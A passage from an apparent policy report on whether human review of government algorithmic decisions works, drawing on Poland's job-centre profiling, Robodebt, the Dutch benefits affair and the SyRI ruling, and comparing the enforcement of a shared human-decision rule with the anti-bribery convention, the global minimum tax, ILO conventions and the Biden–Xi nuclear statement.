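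The low override rate is unlikely to mean that the recommendations were good, because the ministry had adjusted the formula to divide the unemployed into three groups of preset sizes, at first 20, 60 and 20 per cent, without analysing what support people needed. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work.

The working conditions offer a better explanation. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. Counsellors could accept the recommendation without giving a reason, but they had to type a justification if they changed a profile, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff lacked time to consider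 decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

But counsellors had more influence than the override figures suggest, because they chose how to record people's answers. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not one of them. For homeless people, one counsellor selected "too much competition" if the main problem was having no address, and poor self-presentation if it was hygiene. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. About a third of the unemployed were in that profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right to appeal.

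An official can therefore affect the outcome without overruling the software, and an inspector who looked only at overrides would miss this influence. It did not always help the claimant. On the ministry's advice, counsellors often hid the questionnaire from the people they interviewed, so those people could not correct a wrong entry. In the disability claimant's case, much would depend on whether the official who entered her walking distance asked about her bad days.

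### Green's criticism and his alternative

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes the best-known case against relying on human oversight. Green uses the term to mean a person's judgement on an individual case, so his criticism covers both prior human decisions and human review. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he examined, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

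His first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, which is to overrule the software in the right cases. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overruled statistical risk scores, but often to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

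Green sees a mismatch when agencies adopt software because they think it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes. Explanations of the software's output don't reliably help people catch errors, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

The second objection is that oversight policies make defective systems look acceptable and shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers, who chose to deploy the system, bore more responsibility than the officers who used it.

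This objection would hold even if the officers were good at spotting errors. If an agency shouldn't be using a system at all, careful case-by-case checks only make the system easier to defend. An official who signs the refusal of the disability claim may also take the blame for a form someone else designed and a caseload someone else set.

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes system before using it. He does not want governments to let the software run alone. The agency would have to show that the system is lawful and reliable enough for the task, and that the task does not need more discretion than software can provide. If the agency relies on people to catch errors, it would also have to produce evidence that they can. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring the results once the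 system is in use.

The public or an elected body would then decide whether to approve the system. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. National agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as American agencies do when they make regulations.

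His proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, but it does not require humans to make the decisions. He would let trustworthy software make most or all of them where a task needs little discretion. That answers concerns about accuracy better than a compulsory signature does, but it does not satisfy someone who wants many officials across the state to act as a check on those in power.

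### What can make review work

Not all the evidence supports Green. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool used a statistical model to score the risk to the child, and a technical fault had caused it to show some wrong scores. Staff changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

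The staff also had independent information from the caller and other records, while a Polish counsellor had a few minutes and a form. The comparison suggests that independent information matters a great deal, though the two tools also differed in many other ways. It does not show that staff would notice a bias that shifted every score in the same direction, since no single case would look odd.

Other research supports giving reviewers more time and holding them accountable for their work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on software, and one in which accountability reduced it. But reviewers have to be accountable for agreeing with the software as well as for overriding it. The Polish counsellors were accountable for overrides, which gave them a reason to accept the recommendation.

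Training also reduces automation bias, but Green notes that it doesn't eliminate it. He considers it more promising to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. An official who had written "eligible, with doubts about mobility" would then have to explain to herself why she now agreed with the software's suggestion to refuse. The agency would save less time than it hoped, because she would have to read the file first.

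*How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the Polish system, criticises earlier research for focusing on people's cognitive limits. It identifies four kinds of influence on how staff oversee software: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Governments can change most of these. Green may therefore be too pessimistic about what officials can do, but he is right that an agency should have to show that its arrangements work. His suggestion to begin with members of the public has a weakness, because the Dutch civil servants did not show the selective adherence seen in the previous experiment.

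Almost all of this evidence comes from tools that produce a score, a match or a category. A language model can summarise the disability claimant's file and draft a refusal with reasons, so the official may never see details the summary left out. A fluent explanation could also make a wrong result more convincing, as simpler explanations did in the experiments Green cites.

Evidence on officials who use language models to decide cases is still scarce. The British government tried out Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. The main result was their own estimate that it saved them 26 minutes a day, which does not measure whether they would notice a wrong draft decision. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 hiring experiment, tested human oversight more directly. Its 528 participants screened job applications with simulated AI recommendations that favoured particular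 racial groups, and they chose the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not officials, but the result gives no reason to expect newer tools to be easier to oversee.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes people from a step that needs them. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no better evidence, the government often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

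If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second, averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The system could then demand repayment of benefits she had been entitled to. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for payslips. From 2016, the government automated most of this work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

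Robodebt used arithmetic, not AI, and the mistake was in the rule that people had chosen. Staff who processed cases by hand in the scheme's first phase also used averaging. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it. The government eventually accepted that it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

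People were much more involved in the Dutch affair. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by risk, with Dutch citizenship as one of the factors. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could look for faults in the file, but they couldn't judge whether the high score was justified.

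Much of the harm had little to do with the model. In one investigation, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected a childminding agency of fraud. The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could mean a parent had to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

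An official who carefully examined each Dutch case could still have ruined a family by applying the rule as her superiors understood it. In Australia, a person who checked the division by 26 would have found no error in the arithmetic. Individual review would have helped only if the reviewer could question the method, obtain the missing facts and refuse to enforce a result that the law did not support.

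Both affairs also weaken the argument that officials protect the public by refusing wrongful orders. Some officials objected, but many of their colleagues carried on. In 2017, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority wrote that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors ignored the advice. The warnings did leave a written record that later helped investigators establish what the authorities had known. Fully automated agencies would have fewer people able to write such warnings.

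### What a rule would have to specify

Calling for "meaningful" involvement does not settle any of this. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that European data-protection law has not fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. Nor can a rule simply prohibit automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to prove software unduly influenced someone if people disagree about what the unbiased result would have been, and considers expert testimony the only workable proof for now.

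A rule could instead specify working conditions and require testing of the results. The table applies this approach to the disability claim, and each requirement is meant to prevent a failure shown in the evidence above.

| Requirement | In the disability claimant's case | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Review before harm | An official considers any likely refusal before it takes effect | Robodebt left people to disprove debts afterwards |
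| Independent information | The official reads the medical file, hears the claimant and records a first view before seeing the recommendation | Dutch officials did not know why the model had flagged a parent |
| Equal effort to agree or disagree | The official gives reasons either way and suffers no penalty for an honest override | Polish counsellors had to justify only their changes |
| Enough time | The agency limits the number of cases per official | Polish interviews lasted about five minutes |
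| Power to question the system | Officials can report a faulty form or an unlawful rule to someone who must investigate and can suspend its use | Both scandals continued despite internal warnings |
| Evidence that review works | The agency tests whether its officials catch errors, before and during use | Many policies assume that people can do this |

These conditions depend on each other. An hour for each file would not affect the outcome if the official had no power to change it, and an official with full powers could hardly use them while handling 200 files a day. Requiring a minimum time per file can also fail by itself, because an official can leave a file open on the screen without reading it.

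The last requirement is the most useful safeguard against such empty compliance. An agency could insert realistic test cases with known errors into its officials' work, with the software wrongly recommending refusal in some and approval in others. Using both kinds would show whether officials could tell good advice from bad or were just overruling more of it. The method works only where the agency knows the right answer, so it suits errors such as a misread medical report better than contested judgements about fairness. It would not have exposed the unlawful averaging in Robodebt if the people who wrote the test cases had also thought averaging was valid.

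Real review would still take much less than the three hours that Nevada's referees once spent. Software could grant the straightforward claims, and if an official spent 45 minutes on each of the 100,000 likely refusals, the agency would need about 47 reviewers. A rival that required only a five-minute signature would need about five. States that wanted to remove this difference would have to agree on the conditions of review, including caseloads and error tests, not just on the presence of an official.

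## Have other international agreements removed a competitive penalty?

None of the instruments described so far sets caseloads or error tests for officials, so the best evidence on whether governments would keep a promise to set them comes from other fields. Governments have made agreements on bribery, company tax, working conditions and nuclear weapons, often because each feared losing out if it acted alone. The global minimum tax comes closest to removing a competitive penalty, because other countries can collect the tax that a low-tax country gives up. Since January 2026, however, it has had a large exception for American companies.

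### Bribery abroad

In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, wherever the bribe took place. American firms complained that they were losing business to competitors whose governments had no such law, and in 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate with other wealthy countries. According to *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026), these complaints played a critical role in the American push for the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997. The United States wanted to keep a costly rule and have its rivals adopt it too, which is also the aim of a shared human-decision requirement.

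The complaints may have exaggerated the competitive penalty. Crippa examined where 3,871 companies invested between 2006 and 2011. Companies subject to anti-bribery laws were 27 per cent more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries, but 52 per cent less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. Perhaps a legal ban helps a company refuse to pay bribes where officials will back down, but keeps it out of countries where they insist.

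The Convention has 46 parties, which must each make bribing foreign officials a crime under their own law. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026), these countries and Ukraine, which is joining, account for over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90 per cent of outward foreign investment. But China, India and Singapore are not parties, so a member's firms can still lose a contract to a competitor that faces no such ban.

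Members review each other's conduct. Early reviews checked whether a country had passed a suitable law and was applying it correctly. Since 2010 (the OECD's Phase 3), reviewers have also examined whether the country punishes its companies. The reviewers visit the country and publish a report that it cannot veto. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, report that reviewers criticised Australia because only one of 28 referrals to its federal police had led to prosecutions.

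Parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention can prosecute companies that pay foreign bribes, but a government that ignores the bribery risks little more than a critical report. Drago Kos, then chair of the OECD group that reviews enforcement of the convention, said of its members that "we cannot literally force them to do anything". By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, but sixteen parties had reported no sanctions of any kind.

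Other countries can partly make up for an inactive government by prosecuting its firms themselves. Crippa and colleagues collected 1,445 cases of proven or alleged cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. In 351 of them, the first country to act was neither the company's home nor the place where it allegedly paid the bribe. The United States acted first in 231 of those. anticor.world (2026) also reports that the OECD found 31 cases between December 2008 and March 2026 in which several countries coordinated action against a company, beginning with the German firm Siemens.

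However, these prosecutions don't seem to make the company's own government more active. After accounting for how much each country exports to highly corrupt places, Acorn and Allen found in *Transnational Legal Spillover* that an American case against a foreign company no longer predicted that its home country would start enforcing its own law.

### Who pays the bribes now?

Companies rarely admit to bribery, especially if their governments prosecute it, so Jensen and Malesky used a list experiment on foreign firms in Vietnam. In this kind of survey, some firms receive a list of harmless activities and others receive the same list with bribery added. Each firm reports only how many it has engaged in. If the average is 2 for the short list and 2.25 for the long one, about a quarter of the firms paid bribes, though nobody can tell which ones.

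About a quarter of the firms had paid informal fees to register in Vietnam. After Phase 3 began in 2010, the share fell by nearly twenty percentage points among firms from member countries. Most of the fall came from firms whose governments actively enforced the law. The results for bribery in government procurement were unclear.

Bribery rose among firms from countries outside the Convention by enough to offset the fall among members' firms, according to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*. Jensen and Malesky wrote in a summary of their research that they had not expected this and could not be sure why it happened. Bribery might have been rising throughout Vietnam, or officials might have demanded more from the firms that still paid. In *“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021)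 built a model in which the Convention causes the increase. When members' firms stop bribing, an outside firm's bribe is more likely to win the contract, so the firm has more reason to offer one.

Crippa and colleagues tested this idea on 195 countries. They counted only cases that authorities outside the company's home country had acted on first, because otherwise a government that prosecuted more of its own firms would seem to have more corrupt ones. They then compared markets where members' firms faced few competitors from non-member countries with markets where they faced many.

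In the third of markets with the least outside competition, Phase 3 reduced bribery by members' firms by about 0.0007 cases a year for each pair of countries. That is small because most pairs have no known cases, but it equals the average for pairs in which the firms' home country had not reached Phase 3. In the third with the most outside competition, bribery by members' firms fell by 0.002 relative to bribery by outsiders. If members' firms cut back by 0.0007 there too, bribery by outsiders rose by 0.0013, almost twice as much as the Convention prevented.

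This estimate assumes that members' firms cut back equally everywhere. It also relies on known cases, so it would be wrong if prosecutors had become more interested in firms from outside the Convention. But it agrees with the Vietnamese results, which came from a quite different method.

An agreement to require human decisions could also give countries outside it a stronger reason to automate decisions that countries compete over. If most countries agreed that an official must decide every factory permit, a country outside the agreement would attract more investors by automating permits and issuing them in a day. Disability claims would be much less affected, because countries don't compete for them.

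### The American retreat in 2025

The United States had been the Convention's most active enforcer, but in February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in FCPA enforcement. In *Executive Order 14209* (2025), he argued that the authorities had stretched the law beyond its proper bounds and harmed American interests. The White House argued in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), that national security depended on American companies gaining "strategic commercial advantages". American firms had complained of a disadvantage before the treaty existed, and their government was now making a similar complaint even though 45 other countries had joined the treaty.

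The pause ended in June 2025, when the Justice Department issued new guidelines. These prioritize bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or harms the competitiveness of American companies. Officials insist they still enforce the law, and Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025 the department resolved cases with two companies and indicted a third.

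Nephew's *A Year Later* (2026) concludes that the pause, staff cuts and reversals on sanctions have weakened American enforcement. The record in 2026 supports him. McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* reports that the department's list of corporate cases, last updated in July, includes only one from that year. Scoular, a US company, agreed to pay over $10 million because customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials on its behalf. Prosecutors still pursue individuals, and a former sales manager at an aircraft-maintenance firm pleaded guilty in October. Bribery cases take years to build, so the full effect of the new policy may not be visible yet.

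The United States made this change without leaving the Convention. Article 5 forbids governments from letting national economic interest influence their investigations and prosecutions, and guidelines that favour cases where the misconduct harmed American competitiveness are hard to reconcile with that. But reviewers can only criticise the guidelines. A government that had promised to keep officials in charge of decisions could retreat in the same way, by leaving the promise in place and cutting the staff who carried it out.

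Other members have not simply followed the American example. *One Door Closes, Another Opens* (Stoller, 2026) describes a new EU directive that allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign-bribery investigations that month. *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* (Carothers, 2026) also identifies sources of resilience in the United States and abroad. Once countries have passed laws and trained prosecutors, they may keep enforcing a rule even when an important rival stops.

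### A tax that other countries can collect

For decades, countries competed for multinational companies by cutting taxes on profits. A country that kept its rate high risked losing investment, or at least seeing companies report their profits elsewhere. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational groups.

Suppose a Danish group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent. The group pays €5 million there, which is €10 million less than the 15 per cent minimum, leaving aside the rules' allowance for staff and equipment. The low-tax country can collect the €10 million itself through a *domestic top-up tax*. If it doesn't, Denmark can collect the money from the parent company under the *income inclusion rule*. If Denmark doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can do so under the *undertaxed profits rule*,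 which Deloitte's *Tax News & Views* (2026) describes as a backstop.

The table shows who collects what, in millions of euros. Its last two rows apply the 2026 exception to the same profits.

| Situation | Low-tax country collects | Other countries collect under the minimum-tax rules | Group pays under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Danish group, no domestic top-up | 5 | 10 | 15 |
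| Danish group, domestic top-up | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| American group, no domestic top-up | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| American group, domestic top-up | 15 | 0 | 15 |

With a Danish group, the low-tax country gains nothing by refusing to take part. The group pays €15 million either way, and the country forgoes €10 million it could have collected. Nobody has to prove that the country broke a promise or persuade other governments to punish it. Denmark only has to collect a tax. The design is attractive because Denmark gains revenue by imposing the penalty, while few punishments in international relations are profitable for the country that imposes them.

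The tax also relies on information that governments already know how to check. A group reports its profits and taxes country by country, and auditors and tax inspectors can compare these figures with its accounts. Results are still scarce because the first countries began applying the tax in 2024 and the first returns were due only in mid-2026.

The United States never adopted the rules, although it has minimum taxes of its own. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed that American groups should be exempt from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) gives the official reason, that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* (2026) attributes the agreement partly to the dispute over tariffs and American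 opposition to other countries' digital services taxes. Some EU states were still objecting in December.

The wider group of 147 countries and territories that negotiates these rules accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026. It covers financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026. According to RSM, only the United States qualified when the deal was announced. Other countries can ask for the same treatment if their tax systems meet the criteria.

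According to Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*, American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes. The exemption matters most in low-tax countries that have no such tax. In the example, an American group would pay €5 million there, plus whatever it owed under American law. A low-tax country might therefore drop its domestic top-up tax to attract American groups. According to RegFollower, the January deal includes a later review of whether competition remains fair, but companies may have moved profits or investments by then.

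The penalty therefore depends on other countries being willing to collect it. They would readily collect it from a group based in a small country, but during a dispute over tariffs they gave up two of their three ways of taxing American groups. Even a well-designed agreement on human decisions would face the same difficulty if the country breaking it were powerful enough to threaten the others.

The tax might still help countries afford their officials, because it eases the fear of losing capital described in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model. A country that pays its benefits officials from a 15 per cent tax on profits has less reason to fear losing business to a country that charges 5 per cent, although a country that charges 25 per cent can still lose business to one that charges 15.

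### Working conditions and weak sanctions

The constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, states that a country's failure to adopt humane working conditions is an obstacle to other countries that want to improve theirs. For example, a factory owner who has to limit the working day may lose orders to a foreign competitor who doesn't. The ILO's founders hoped that common standards would protect countries that treated workers well.

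The ILO now has 187 member states and has adopted about 190 conventions. Governments, employers and workers all take part in drafting them, but each country chooses which ones to ratify. Countries must report on how they apply the conventions they ratify, and a committee of experts comments on the reports. Unions can also submit complaints. Under its constitution, the ILO can recommend action against a member that ignores the findings of a formal inquiry, but it has used this power only twice, against Myanmar in 2000 and Belarus in 2023.

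Ratification by itself seems to do little for workers. In *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, Peksen and Blanton compared the records of countries that had and had not ratified seven fundamental conventions between 1981 and 2011. Those that had ratified them tended to respect worker rights less. Governments with poor records may ratify to improve their image, so this doesn't prove that ratification made conditions worse. Other research has found that wages and welfare provision often rise after ratification.

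The ILO's monitoring has had more encouraging results. Among 177 member states between 1985 and 2012, its reports on collective labour rights led governments to comply better on paper. The reports changed governments' conduct more when third parties had contributed to them. A union, for example, knows whether an employer dismissed strike organisers, which a ministry's favourable description of its laws may leave out. Similarly, welfare-rights groups could tell an international monitor more about a benefits office than its ministry would.

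If governments ratified mainly to restrain their trade rivals, they would want to know whether those rivals complied. The pattern of ratifications across 187 countries and 40 years gives some support to this explanation, but more to the view that governments do what is expected among countries like their own. An earlier study of 97 countries found that neither income nor openness to trade explained when they ratified. A government that joins for its reputation gets what it wants by signing, so it may not watch its rivals closely afterwards.

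### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn noted that the official Chinese summary of the meeting contained the same point. WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* reports that China had not said this before.

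Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons could be dangerous for a country acting alone if its rival's machines could launch an attack faster than its leaders could respond. Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI that control, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the agreement did not come from a fear that either country was about to do so. *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) quotes him as calling human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in its 2022 nuclear review. The agreement therefore required very little of either country.

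The statement was also narrow, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that might detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. A president with six minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still formally be in control, much like the Nevada referee with five minutes per ruling. The statement also leaves out Russia and the other nuclear powers. For other military uses of AI, the two leaders only stressed the need to be prudent and responsible.

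The statement is not a treaty, and it created no inspections and set no consequence for breaking it. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so each has to rely on what it believes about the other's intentions. As a public promise, the statement may still help a little if the two governments are in an assurance game.

The agreement has no expiry date, and either government can abandon it without notice. Biden left office two months after the meeting, and the American text is now on the archived website of his White House. The agreement does not legally bind his successor and never legally bound China. It remains a public record that either government could cite if the other seemed to be giving machines more control.

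### Where the comparisons fail

Bribes and profits leave records in company accounts, and other countries can fine or tax a company that has offices or bank accounts there. When a government uses software to refuse a disability claim, it usually leaves nothing abroad for another country to act on.

| Agreement | What outsiders can check | What another country can do | The same problem in a benefits office |
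|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Bribery Convention | Payments, accounts, witnesses | Prosecute the company | No company took the decision, and a log may show only that an official clicked "approve" |
| Minimum tax | Profits and taxes in each country | Collect the missing tax | The salaries saved stay in the other government's budget |
| ILO conventions | Workplaces, union complaints | Criticise, or restrict imports where trade law allows | No goods cross a border |
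| Biden–Xi statement | Very little | Change its own nuclear policy | Few countries feel threatened by a neighbour's welfare decisions |

Countries can rarely prosecute a foreign government, because state immunity generally prevents one country's courts from judging how another exercises public power. If Spain automated its disability refusals, a French court could not fine the Spanish benefits agency the way an American court can fine a French company for bribery. The company that supplied the software would be easier to prosecute, but it doesn't decide whether officials read the files.

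A foreign ministry could try other forms of pressure, such as tariffs or limits on cooperation, but these would burden its own importers or police for the sake of claimants in another country. A tax authority that collects a top-up tax avoids this problem because it gains revenue at home. The EU can do more against its own members, since the Commission can take them to a court with the power to fine them, but only where EU law requires a human decision.

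Competitors also help to expose bribery, because a firm that loses a contract to a rival's bribe may know what happened and has a reason to report it. If a country loses a factory because its neighbour issues permits by software, the investor has done nothing wrong and the neighbour may have announced the policy openly. If software refuses a disability claim, the claimant is harmed but may not know that no official read the claim, and has no reason to tell a foreign government.

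The precedents also concern conduct that is easier to define than a meaningful human decision. Investigators can argue over whether a payment was a bribe, but a transfer of $400,000 to customs officials is hard to mistake for anything else. Tax inspectors can calculate that €5 million in tax on €100 million of profit is less than 15 per cent. Inspectors checking whether an official really judged a case would have no comparable measure.

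Peer review is the easiest part of these agreements to transfer, because it requires neither a company to prosecute nor a tax to collect. Officials from one country could visit another's benefits office, examine a sample of refusals and publish a report that its government could not block. But in Vietnam, bribery fell mainly among firms whose governments actively punished it. No outside prosecutor could punish a benefits office, so the reviewers would have to persuade the same government that had saved money by dismissing the office's officials.

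## Could a shared human-decision rule be checked and enforced?

Inspectors can often show that officials had too little time to judge each case, even though they can't observe the judgement itself. Suppose a benefits agency decides 200,000 disability claims a year and says that an official makes every decision. It employs 10 officials for this work, each working 1,500 hours a year after holidays and training. Together they have 15,000 hours, or 4.5 minutes per claim. If a proper decision takes 45 minutes, the agency would need 100 officials.

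Most governments already collect these figures for their budgets, and an agency can't use more working time than it pays for. But the calculation gives only an average. The reviewers could spend half a minute on each of 180,000 simple cases and about 40 minutes on each of the other 20,000, which might be a sensible use of their time. An inspector would need other evidence to distinguish this agency from one whose officials hurried through everything.

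### What an inspector could measure

| Measure | What it shows | How an agency could game it | Sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff against caseload | The most time officials can have spent on average | Count managers or other teams as reviewers | Almost none |
| Minutes per case | How long each file was open | Leave files open on the screen | Individual officials' working habits |
| Override rate | How often officials reject the software's proposal | Have staff make trivial changes | Almost none, if published as totals |
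| Appeals and their results | How many contested decisions were wrong | Make appeals difficult, or settle strong cases early | Almost none, if published as totals |
| Public algorithm register | Which systems the agency says it uses | Leave a system out, or describe it as minor | Fraud criteria, if entries are detailed |
| Decision logs and case files | What the official saw, did and wrote | Have software write the official's reasons | Medical and financial records |
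| Test cases | Whether officials catch known errors | Warn the staff, or plant only obvious errors | None, if the claimants are invented |

An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If officials reject 1 per cent of proposals, the software may be very good, or the officials may sign whatever they see. If a treaty required an override rate of at least 5 per cent, an agency could tell its staff to change awards by a few cents until they reached the target. A high rate may also be a bad sign. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as an indicator, but warns that a system needing frequent correction is probably unfit for use.

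Appeals reveal errors only among people who know how to appeal and have the energy to do so. An auditor can avoid this problem by re-deciding a random sample of cases. If 2 per cent of refusals are wrong, a sample of 400 refusals should contain about eight errors, and the auditor could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 1 and 4 per cent. At 45 minutes per file, this would take 300 hours. The EDPS's example of sampling 10 per cent of the logs would mean 20,000 cases here. That is far more than an auditor needs to estimate the overall error rate, though it might reveal rare faults that a small sample would miss.

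Test cases are the best evidence of whether officials add anything. The EDPS suggests planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. At 4.5 minutes each, 200 invented claims would take only 15 hours of the agency's time, and an office that signed everything would miss nearly all the planted errors. An outside body should write the claims and insert them without warning, because an agency that tests itself has an incentive to make the test easy. The outside body must also be able to withdraw the claims before the agency sends a letter or a payment.

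Registers depend on how agencies classify their own systems. American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them about this and found that some had complied, others had reclassified their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some of the reclassifications may have been correct, but a list of systems would not show which. Agencies can also obtain waivers, which they must disclose publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

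Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that Britain's safeguards for automated decisions do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even where AI materially influenced the result. The official must still take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts, which English lawyers call the Tameside duty. A log showing that the official signed a refusal without opening the medical report could help a claimant prove a breach of this duty.

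Checking files properly means reading them, and few disabled people would want a foreign inspector to see their medical history. A national auditor could read the files and give other governments only the error rates and the method. The criteria for detecting fraud are harder to share. Britain's benefits department told IBTimes UK that some of its model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. The EU's AI Act makes a similar allowance. It requires authorities to register the high-risk systems they use, but the entries for policing, migration and border control are not public.

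### Systems that courts and watchdogs have challenged

Secrecy was decisive in the Dutch case on SyRI, a system for detecting benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. At the request of municipalities and other agencies, the government combined data from up to 17 categories, including work, housing and taxes, and compared them with a risk model. The model produced "risk reports" on people worth investigating. The reports could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the people concerned.

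A coalition of civil-society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade-union federation joined them. In February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life and had no binding effect (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The government had described the model as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose it, because people might then adjust their behaviour. The court could not check the description, and it found the use of SyRI not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

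The judgment did not establish a right to a human decision. The court left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, though it found that a report significantly affected the person's private life. It ruled against the law even though the government had stressed that an official would examine any discrepancy before a decision with legal consequences. A shared human-decision rule could treat secrecy similarly, by presuming that an agency has broken the rule if it withholds the evidence needed to check compliance. Even so, enforcement was slow. The SyRI law took effect in January 2014, and the claimants did not sue until March 2018.

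In South Africa, a court intervened in a much larger programme. Gaffley's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* describes a grant of 370 rand (about $23) a month for people with almost no income. People could apply only online, and appeals were online too. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government records, and its decision was often final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal.

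In October 2026, Australia's federal ombudsman criticised the country's aged-care tool, whose results assessors can't override. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that he found it unreasonable, unfair and without enough human oversight. The responsible agency had not verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The ombudsman asked the government to change the law so that assessors could correct the results, and doubted that a review procedure announced in July was enough. But he can only make recommendations, unlike the Dutch and South African courts, which could declare rules invalid.

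In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed the largest recent penalty under Article 22, fining Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts over low ratings or suspected fraud. The fine was almost 2 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), and Uber has appealed. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making – Lessons (To Be) Learned* notes that no human had assessed the cases, which made this breach easier to prove than one by an agency whose officials spend 4.5 minutes on each file.

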